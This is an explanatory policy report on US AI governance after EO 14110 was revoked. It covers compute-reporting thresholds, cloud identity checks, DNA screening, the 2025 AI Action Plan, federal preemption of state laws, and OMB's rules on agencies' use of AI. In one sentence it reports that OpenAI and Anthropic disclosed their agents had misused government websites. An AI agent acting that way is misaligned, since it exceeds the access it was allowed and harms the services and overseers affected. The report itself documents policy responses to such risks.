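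Tying AI policy to aims that Trump shared worked better, though less well than it first appears. His administration kept building data centers, restricting China's access to chips, securing federal networks and testing AI for military use, but it had its own reasons for all of this and would probably have done most of it without Biden's documents. The national security framing may have helped NSM-25 outlast EO 14110 by sixteen months. But in 2026 Trump's officials kept the parts they wanted and removed the two provisions that mattered most to AI safety advocates: the institute's central role in frontier-model testing and the export control on model weights.

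## What did revoking Executive Order 14110 end?

Trump revoked EO 14110, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised. This ended the ongoing requirement for developers of the largest AI models to report to the Commerce Department, and agencies no longer had to finish the work the order had assigned them. Guidance and rules that agencies had already completed stayed in place.

### The promise to repeal it

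The Republican National Committee's executive committee approved the platform on 8 July 2024, and convention delegates adopted it a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The platform called for repealing Biden's "dangerous" order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the development of AI. Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Defense One (2024) reported that Trump had already promised at a rally in late 2023 to repeal the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans.

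The platform did not name any provision of the order. The complaint about left-wing ideas fits the order's sections on equity and civil rights. The complaint about innovation is harder to match to the text, because most of the order assigned tasks to federal agencies, and Commerce estimated that the order's reporting requirement would apply to at most 15 companies.

Outside critics were more specific. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in its *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that Biden had claimed too much authority and derailed bipartisan momentum for a law. The Mercatus Center objected to basing the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to secure the nation's defense. Both objections concern how Biden acted more than what he asked companies to do. Thierer may overstate the momentum, since the AI laws Congress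 had passed by then were narrow.

### The two orders of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed EO 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. EO 14110 is the 59th item on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section criticizes Biden's policies on diversity, the border, climate and inflation but gives no reason for revoking the AI order.

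EO 14148 also started two reviews that affected AI. The directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House offices, had to review everything the government had done under the 78 documents and rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The national security advisor had until 6 March 2025 to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda Trump should rescind. That review covered NSM-25, but Trump left it in place until June 2026.

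EO 14179 followed on 23 January with a separate review of AI policy alone. Section 5, in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets out the steps:

1. The president's science and technology adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security advisor had to review immediately all policies, regulations and other actions taken under EO 14110.
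2. Together with agency heads, they had to identify anything that conflicted with the new national policy or stood in its way. That policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.
3. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind each of those actions, or propose to do so.
4. Where an agency could not finish this immediately, it had to grant every exemption that the existing rules allowed in the meantime.

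Suspending a measure means not applying it for a time, revising it means changing its text, and rescinding it means withdrawing it altogether. Because final rules are slow to change, the order let agencies "propose" a change and told them to use exemptions while they waited. Agencies could act only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", so the order gave them no new power to ignore a rule.

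The order left the three advisers to interpret the test, which could cover almost anything or almost nothing. They could treat a testing guideline as an obstacle to dominance because it slowed companies down, or as a support for it because it made American products more reliable. The order set no date for finishing the review and did not require them to publish their findings. It did give OMB 60 days to revise its memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI, and the advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

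Lawyers could not tell at first how much the revocation would change. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) noted that agencies and companies had already begun many actions under EO 14110, and that it was unclear which should stop. The American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2025) said it was also unclear whether the new order would rescind visa policies for AI experts and entrepreneurs.

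EO 14148 revoked Biden's EO 14110 three days before EO 14179 was issued, and neither order cancelled all the actions taken under EO 14110. Some later accounts overstate what was revoked. The OECD (2026), the intergovernmental economic organization, writes in a database entry that EO 14179 revoked EO 14110 "and all actions taken under it".

### Why finished work outlived the order

Revoking EO 14110 withdrew its instructions to officials but did not undo what they had already done. For example, the order required the Secretary of Defense to contract with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a study of how AI could increase biosecurity risks. Once signed, the contract no longer depended on the order, and the department would have had to cancel it separately.

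The revocation also left guidance and final rules in place, because they rest on agencies' own powers. By July 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services had issued a final rule on how nondiscrimination requirements in health programs apply to AI. Defense One listed this rule among the order's results. Revoking the order did not repeal the rule, though it removed Biden's reason for wanting it.

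Revoking EO 14110 freed agencies from finishing work the order had required. Section 4.7 gave a council of federal data officers 270 days to write guidelines for spotting government data that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or autonomous cyberweapons. Agencies then had 180 days to review all the data in their inventories. If the council took its full 270 days, those reviews were due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order.

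The order set out a similar series of steps for labeling AI-generated content. Commerce had to report on methods such as watermarking, which embeds information in content to show where it came from, and then write guidance. OMB then had to tell agencies how to label and authenticate what they published. If each office had used all its time, this last step would have been due in June 2025. Biden's officials met the early deadlines, but the new administration withdrew the assignment before the final one.

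### Reports on the largest models

Section 4.2 of EO 14110, in the Federal Register, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one. The reports had to cover:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them
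- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or behave dangerously

Until NIST wrote testing guidance, companies had to report any red-team tests they had run of a model's ability to help develop biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, influence events, or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

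The order set a provisional threshold of more than 10^26 operations, meaning basic calculations, over the whole of a model's training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 operations. Another half a trillion tokens would bring the total above the 10^26 threshold.

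The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with fast connections between the machines. A cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum, or in about a month at 40 percent of that maximum.

Commerce began with a single survey. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent mandatory questions on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made reporting regular:

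1. Every quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run or cluster above the threshold that it had under way or planned for the next six months.
2. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

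According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), a company that failed to comply could face a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual could face up to a year in prison. The proposal also would have raised the minimum networking speed for a cluster to be covered by the rule from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

The reporting burden looks small for companies of this size. Commerce expected all the new respondents together to spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It put the number of companies above the thresholds at zero to 15. The department was preparing for the next generation of models, and noted that the training threshold exceeded all or virtually all models then in use.

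Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and Biden left office before Commerce issued a final version. The revocation then removed the instruction that had led to both the survey and the proposed rule. Companies had answered Commerce's questions once, but the proposed quarterly reporting never began.

Commerce kept its power to demand information from AI developers. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, and Obama had delegated that power to Commerce in 2012 through EO 13603. Trump's order of 20 January left EO 13603 in place. Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) describes EO 13603 as a standing framework for using the act, rather than an emergency measure. Trump amended it in 2026 but did not revoke it. The amendment changed, among other things, who settles disputes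 between departments over energy, according to the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump's Commerce Department could therefore have sent developers another mandatory survey, but it was no longer required to.

The scope of that power is debatable. Commerce reasoned that defense companies would build these models into weapons, satellites and security software, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. It added that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. This reasoning is a good basis for questions about cybersecurity but a weaker one for permanently requiring reports on every large training run, whatever its purpose. A company could have challenged that requirement in court once the rule was final.

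The reporting duty was the most important thing the revocation ended for AI safety, because it was the only one of the main federal measures that compelled companies to disclose the results of their own safety tests. It was still a modest power, since the Commerce Department could not use the reports to stop a training run or delay a release, and the order set no safety standard that a model had to meet.

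### Identity checks for cloud customers

A foreign company can train a powerful model without buying AI chips by renting them from an American cloud provider. EO 14110 required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which these providers would report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would also have to ensure that foreign resellers of their services verified their customers' identities and kept records of names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses.

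Commerce published its proposal on 29 January 2024. It would have required each cloud provider to keep a written, risk-based customer identification program, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security compared this to the "know your customer" checks already required in other industries. The proposal would also have let the government restrict some foreign users' access to American cloud services.

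Part of this proposal had an older basis. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the proposal carried out both EO 14110 and EO 13984, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. EO 13984 was not among the 78 documents Trump revoked in 2025. Both orders also relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that Obama had declared in 2015. In a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, sent with a copy of EO 14148, Trump confirmed that this emergency remained in effect.

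The revocation removed the instruction to make providers report foreign training runs, but Commerce could still write a rule on customer identity under Trump's own order. It had not done so by March 2025, when AGORA collected the copy it used for its entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The revocation alone does not explain the delay, because the proposal had been open for more than a year by then, and Biden's officials had nearly nine months to finish it after comments closed in April 2024.

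The remote-access limits in the November 2026 export rule address part of the same concern, but they regulate the supply of chips to data centers. The government would have learned from identity checks who was using American cloud services.

### DNA synthesis screening

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders check whether the sequence comes from something dangerous, such as a deadly virus, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Biden's officials worried that AI could help more people design harmful sequences, which would make these checks more important.

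EO 14110 gave the White House science office 180 days to write a screening framework and required NIST to start work with the industry on technical specifications. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to require that researchers buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The Department of Homeland Security had to develop ways of testing whether the screening worked and report the results every year.

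The science office published its framework in April 2024. The framework relied on the federal government's influence as a funder and did not directly require suppliers to screen, so a buyer using private money could still go to a supplier that did no screening.

When Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, the framework was already in place, but the funding condition was not due to take effect until 26 April. The revocation did not cancel either. On 5 May, Trump signed EO 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. It gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and kept the idea that federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow it. It also called for enforcement terms under which a research institution that broke the rules could lose its funding.

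Trump's policy was stricter than Biden's on paper, but the science office missed its 3 August 2025 deadline to revise the framework. Until it produced a new version, agencies had a funding condition that referred to a framework the president had told his staff to rewrite.

### Shared computing for researchers

Training and studying large models takes more computing power than most universities can afford. EO 14110 directed the National Science Foundation (NSF) to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource within 90 days. The pilot would give researchers access to computing, data, models and training contributed by federal agencies and companies. The idea came from a task force set up under the National AI Initiative Act.

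NSF launched the National AI Research Resource pilot in January 2024 and kept it running after Trump revoked EO 14110. In 2025 the agency invited proposals for a center to operate a longer-term version. The pilot never needed the order for legal authority, because NSF funds research and research facilities as part of its ordinary work. The order had supplied a deadline and White House pressure, but by 2025 the pilot no longer needed either. It still depended on money from Congress and voluntary contributions from companies.

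### Civil-rights and labor guidance

The order's civil-rights and labor sections mainly required agencies to give advice on how existing law applied to AI. The Secretary of Labor had to publish best practices for employers and explain that companies using AI to monitor workers must still pay them for all the hours they work. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had to issue guidance on how using software to screen tenants or target housing advertisements could violate fair housing law. Other tasks concerned hiring by federal contractors, public benefits, and the use of AI in policing and sentencing.

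Nearly all these tasks had deadlines within the order's first year, and the White House counted everything due in that year as complete. The revocation therefore came too late to stop most of the documents, but it ended the officials' instruction to keep working on the subject. For example, the Attorney General was no longer ordered to coordinate agencies' enforcement of civil-rights laws against discrimination involving AI.

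The civil-rights tasks were more vulnerable than the rest of the program because Trump also revoked orders they relied on. EO 14148 revoked Biden's orders on racial equity and policing, which the tasks cited, and directed agencies to end "unlawful and radical DEI ideology". The next day Trump revoked EO 11246, the 1965 order that had barred federal contractors from discriminating in employment and had been the main basis of the Labor Department's guidance on contractors' hiring systems.

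The statutes behind the guidance did not change. A landlord whose screening software discriminates by race can still violate the Fair Housing Act, and an employer must still pay for hours worked. But people lost an official explanation of the law that they could rely on, and the government probably became less interested in enforcing the law. Guidance of this kind creates no new duties, so a department can withdraw it without a rulemaking or stop mentioning it.

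### What became of each duty

In the table, "lapsed" means that the work was unfinished on 20 January 2025 and the order no longer required anyone to finish it.

| Outcome | Duty under EO 14110 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ended | Reports to Commerce on models above 10^26 operations and on very large clusters | Companies answered one survey in 2024; Commerce kept the power to send another |
| Ended | Coordination of civil-rights enforcement on AI by the Attorney General | The instruction ended, but the civil-rights statutes remained |
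| Lapsed | Rule for quarterly reports | Proposed in September 2024 and not final when Biden left office |
| Lapsed | Rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign training runs | Proposed in January 2024 and not final when Biden left office |
| Lapsed | OMB guidance on labeling the government's own content | Could have fallen due as late as June 2025 |
| Completed | Labor and housing guidance | Published, but open to withdrawal at any time |
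| Continued | Pilot of shared research computing | NSF kept it running and sought an operator for a longer-term version |
| Continued, as a proposal only | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | EO 13984 still provided a legal basis |
| Replaced | DNA synthesis screening framework | EO 14292 ordered a new version, which missed its deadline of August 2025 |
| Replaced | OMB memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI | EO 14179 ordered OMB to revise them within 60 days |

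## What did the new administration want instead?

Trump's officials wanted the United States to build AI faster than China and sell it to the rest of the world. They saw regulation and a shortage of electricity as among the main obstacles. They kept some federal work on AI risk, mostly where it concerned national security, but let companies decide whether to take part.

### Vance's speech in Paris

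On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told world leaders and technology executives at the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making sure AI's growth helps workers.

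His case was largely economic. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) quotes him warning that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). He believed countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories.

Vance did not dismiss every danger. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic opinion piece, quotes him as saying that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". He also promised to stop authoritarian governments from stealing AI and using it for surveillance, propaganda and military power. The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not.

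### The AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House invited public comments on the action plan that EO 14179 had ordered. It published the plan, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July. It contains more than 90 recommended actions, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025), under three headings or "pillars":

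- **Accelerate AI innovation:** remove regulations, support models that anyone can download, fund research, and get government and the armed forces to use more AI.
- **Build American AI infrastructure:** speed up permits for data centers and chip factories, expand the electricity supply, and train workers to build it all.
- **Lead in international AI diplomacy and security:** sell American AI to allies, enforce export controls, and test frontier models for national security risks.

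The introduction reprinted in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This is why exports mattered so much to the administration. If American companies did not supply allied countries, those countries would buy from rivals and come to depend on them.

White House officials expected agencies to carry out the AI Action Plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). But the plan's goals were nonbinding, and many of its recommendations had no deadline.

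### What did the plan keep about risk?

The plan says more about risk than Vance's remark about hand-wringing might suggest. The full recommendations, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), include research on interpretability (how a model arrives at its output), control and robustness. The White House acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood". It justified the research mainly by military need, since commanders cannot safely rely on unpredictable systems.

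The plan also warns that the most powerful models may soon help with cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The White House argued that because the United States leads in AI, these dangers are likely to appear in American models before they appear in those of foreign adversaries, so testing American models gives the government early warning.

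Most of these tasks have a named lead. Many went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. Where the table lists "not confirmed", the agency may still have acted.

| Task | Lead named in the plan | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for national security risks, with their developers | CAISI | Under way, through voluntary work with companies |
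| Research program on interpretability, control and robustness | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency | Not confirmed |
| Guidelines for agencies that evaluate AI systems | NIST, including CAISI | Not confirmed |
| Require federally funded institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen orders | None | The science office missed its August 2025 deadline for a revised screening framework |
| Help DNA suppliers share data on suspicious customers | White House science office | Not confirmed |
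| Include AI in standards for incident response teams | NIST, including CAISI | Related voluntary practices published in October 2026 |
| Center for sharing information on AI security threats | Department of Homeland Security | Not confirmed |

The October 2026 practices are only loosely connected to the plan. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NIST center, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train or test AI agents. For example, developers should limit agents' access to tools and networks. The plan, by contrast, had focused on protecting critical services when AI systems fail. The new practices came shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had misused government websites. Those disclosures probably explain the practices better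 than the plan's recommendation from the previous year does.

The plan kept much of the technical work that safety researchers had asked for. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, praised its provisions on oversight and risk and saw many of them as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) welcomed the provisions on weapons risks, interpretability and standards.

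But the plan did not replace the reporting duty that had ended with EO 14110. A developer could refuse to let CAISI test its model, and the plan proposed no penalty for refusing. The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems.

### The three orders of July 2025

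Trump signed three executive orders on the day he published the plan. One of them, EO 14318, replaced Biden's order on data centers and offered faster permits and fewer conditions.

EO 14319 required agencies to buy only large language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. This carried out a recommendation in the plan and addressed the complaint in the 2024 Republican platform about left-wing ideas in AI. The order applied only to government purchases, so it placed no new duty on companies that did not sell to the government, but it gave developers that wanted federal contracts a reason to change how their models answered political questions. ARI warned that the plan's demand for "objective" models could alienate Democrats worried about misinformation and bias.

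EO 14320 set up the American AI Exports Program. Under the plan, the Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Other agencies would then help arrange sales that met American security requirements. Biden's diffusion rule had limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, whereas Trump's program encouraged friendly countries to buy more. The plan still called for stronger enforcement of export controls, including ways to check where advanced chips are.

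### The effort to override state AI laws

The administration wanted federal law to override many state AI laws, which is called preemption. Congress had passed no general AI law, so states wrote their own. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*.

Republicans first tried to preempt state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium in their 2025 budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The Action Plan, published three weeks later, more cautiously advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, but not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. A second attempt to attach preemption to an unrelated bill also failed, according to PYMNTS's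 *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

Trump then turned to an executive order. EO 14365 of 11 December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigned these tasks:

1. The Attorney General had 30 days to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
2. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. These included laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
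3. Commerce also had 90 days to make states with such laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
4. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The Federal Communications Commission would later consider a national disclosure standard.
5. White House advisers had to draft a law overriding conflicting state laws. It could not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or states' own use of AI.

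The second task mattered most for AI safety because state laws on frontier models, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, rely mainly on disclosure.

The order did not itself invalidate any state law (Baker Botts, 2026). Congress has overridden state rules in other industries by statute. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* cites airline prices and emissions from new cars as examples. Without a similar statute for AI, the administration had to convince courts that the Constitution or an existing federal law already overrode each state law it challenged.

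The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026. In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and the department joined the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law itself compelled discrimination by race and sex, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). No court had ruled when Colorado replaced the law in May with a weaker one that relies on notices to consumers. The FTC missed its 11 March deadline and in July asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law could override laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC had no such power, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

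The broadband condition affected states before Commerce defined it. More than $20 billion of the $42.45 billion program was left over after states planned their construction projects, and Commerce missed the March deadline for saying which states could use the leftover money. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) describes legislators who hesitated over an AI liability bill because they feared losing $900 million. Louisiana legislators dropped or stopped work on four bills after hearing that the White House opposed them.

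In April Senator Brian Schatz asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the only way for states to avoid the "onerous" label was to pass no AI laws. Lutnick answered that they should work together on best practices (Broadband Breakfast, *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’*, 2026). In September the broadband agency assigned some of the money to homes and businesses without service, but said more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

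On 20 March 2026 the White House published principles for a federal law, which Congress would still have to pass. Under these principles, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would still be able to enforce general laws against fraud and protect children and consumers.

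In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed an alternative that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft includes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In July the two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold EO 14110 had used for its reports.

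Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. As of early December, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules, so states could still enforce them unless a court intervened.

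### The case against this approach, and the administration's answers

Trump defended a single federal standard by warning that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race". But this argument could be made against almost any safety rule, however little the rule slowed anyone down. The quarterly reports proposed under EO 14110, for example, would have cost companies very little, so officials would have needed a better reason than competition with China to drop them.

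The administration's own chip policy also weakened its case. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. But the Action Plan kept security testing and export controls, so officials could fairly reply that they objected to burdensome regulation and not to all work on risk.

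A second criticism is that the administration removed federal rules and then attacked the states for writing their own. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, argues that states acted because Congress had not. He wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*).

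David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that 50 different sets of state rules could stifle innovation and endanger the American lead. EO 14365 adds that start-ups find such a patchwork particularly hard to comply with. This concern is reasonable for broad laws like Colorado's, but it applies much less to safety rules that cover only the largest developers. Officials could also point to enforcement of existing law. In November 2026 the Justice Department created a separate task force to coordinate criminal and civil AI cases (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

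The administration's offer of a national standard in place of state rules was a better answer, but its March 2026 proposal did little for frontier safety. The principles listed in the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) cover children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education, but include no safety duties for frontier developers. If Congress had adopted them unchanged, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build the most capable models, and no federal rule would have replaced the state rules. Trump signed an order on frontier-model testing in June 2026, but it relied on voluntary cooperation.

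## What happened to the rules on the government's own use of AI?

OMB kept most of the rules. On 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in EO 14179, it replaced the two Biden-era memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI with two new ones. Agencies must still appoint a chief AI officer, publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and put safeguards on their riskiest systems or stop using them. But the new memoranda make it easier for agencies to decide that a system isn't risky, and they drop several protections for the people affected. They also gave agencies another year to comply.

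The rules reach companies only through government contracts, and they exempt AI in national security systems.

### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

Under Biden, OMB set rules for agencies' use of AI in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the memorandum known as M-24-10. It defined two categories of risky use. AI was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect things such as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. It was "rights-impacting" if an agency relied on its output for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to government services. Agencies had to follow nine minimum practices for both categories and six more for rights-impacting AI.

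OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo merges the two categories into "high-impact AI" and requires seven practices for it.

| Provision | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Required; at least civil service grade 15 in smaller agencies | Required; grade 14 is enough in smaller agencies |
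| Public inventory | Yearly, except for the Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Same |
| Uses presumed risky | 28 entries, with some overlap | 15 entries |
| Ruling out a listed use | Chief AI officer only, after a documented risk assessment; report to OMB within 30 days | An appropriate official notifies the chief AI officer in writing; OMB can ask to see the decision |
| Testing | Realistic testing and an independent evaluation | Testing before deployment; independent review within the impact assessment |
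| Impact assessment | Required; no use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Required; an official signs to accept the risk |
| Discrimination | Measure and reduce disparities between demographic groups | Describe data on protected groups and any planned steps against unlawful discrimination |
| Human oversight | Required | Required |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not among the minimum practices |
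| Appeal to a human | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Required for all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Opting out | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable, with exceptions | Not among the minimum practices |
| Waivers | Allowed if a practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Same test |
| Pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
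| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |

Merging the categories mainly weakened protections for systems that affect people's rights, because most of the six extra practices for those systems disappeared. Protections for safety-related systems improved slightly, because agencies must now offer an appeal for those too.

The list of uses presumed to be risky also became shorter. It no longer includes protecting elections, controlling industrial emissions, monitoring students, detecting emotions, or copying a person's voice without consent. The entry on hiring and firing now covers only federal jobs. Agencies must still treat an unlisted use as high-impact if it meets the general definition, but someone has to recognize that it does. That definition no longer mentions the environment.

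M-25-21 also narrowed the presumption that listed uses of AI are risky. Under both memoranda, AI generally counts as risky when its output is a "principal basis" for an important decision. But M-24-10 applied the presumption to any listed use in which AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, while M-25-21 applies it only if the AI is already a principal basis for the decision. An agency can therefore avoid the presumption by arguing that its staff rely mainly on something else.

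### A benefits-fraud model under both memoranda

Suppose a federal agency pays disability benefits and uses a model to score each claim for signs of fraud. Investigators look into the claims with the highest scores and can stop the payments. Under M-24-10, the agency would have had to take these steps:

1. It would have treated the model as rights-impacting, because fraud detection was on the list and the scores influence whom the agency investigates. Only the chief AI officer could have decided otherwise.
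2. Before relying on the model, it would have written an impact assessment, tested the model in realistic conditions, and had someone outside the development team evaluate it. It would also have checked whether the model performed worse for some demographic groups. If it could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have had to stop using the model for decisions.
3. It would have sought the views of affected communities. OMB did not expect agencies to consult the people they were investigating, but suggested that they consider asking civil society groups or academics.
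4. If the model led the agency to stop someone's payments, it would have had to tell that person and, where practicable, offer a review by a human. Claimants could not have opted out, because the memorandum exempted tools used only to fight fraud.

Fraud detection is still on the list in M-25-21, but the agency could now argue that the investigator's findings, rather than the score, are the principal basis for stopping payments. An official would put this in writing to the chief AI officer, the agency would have to publish a summary of the decision, and none of the seven practices would then apply.

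If the agency accepted that the model was high-impact, it would still have to test the model, assess its impact, train the investigators, monitor the results and offer an appeal. It would no longer specifically have to compare error rates between groups or tell claimants that AI had contributed to the decision. Other laws may require it to explain why it stopped the payments, but a claimant who does not know about the model is unlikely to challenge its score.

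The agency could also start with a pilot in one region. M-25-21 would then require the minimum practices only where practicable. The agency would have to give claimants a choice about taking part, but only "when possible".

### Buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI, so they can meet these requirements only if vendors cooperate. OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), the Biden administration's memorandum on purchases (M-24-18), gave agencies until 1 November 2024 to identify their existing contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, and until 1 December to make those contracts comply. For other AI, it applied to contracts advertised on or after 23 March 2025, and to extensions of older contracts after that date. OMB withdrew the memorandum eleven days later.

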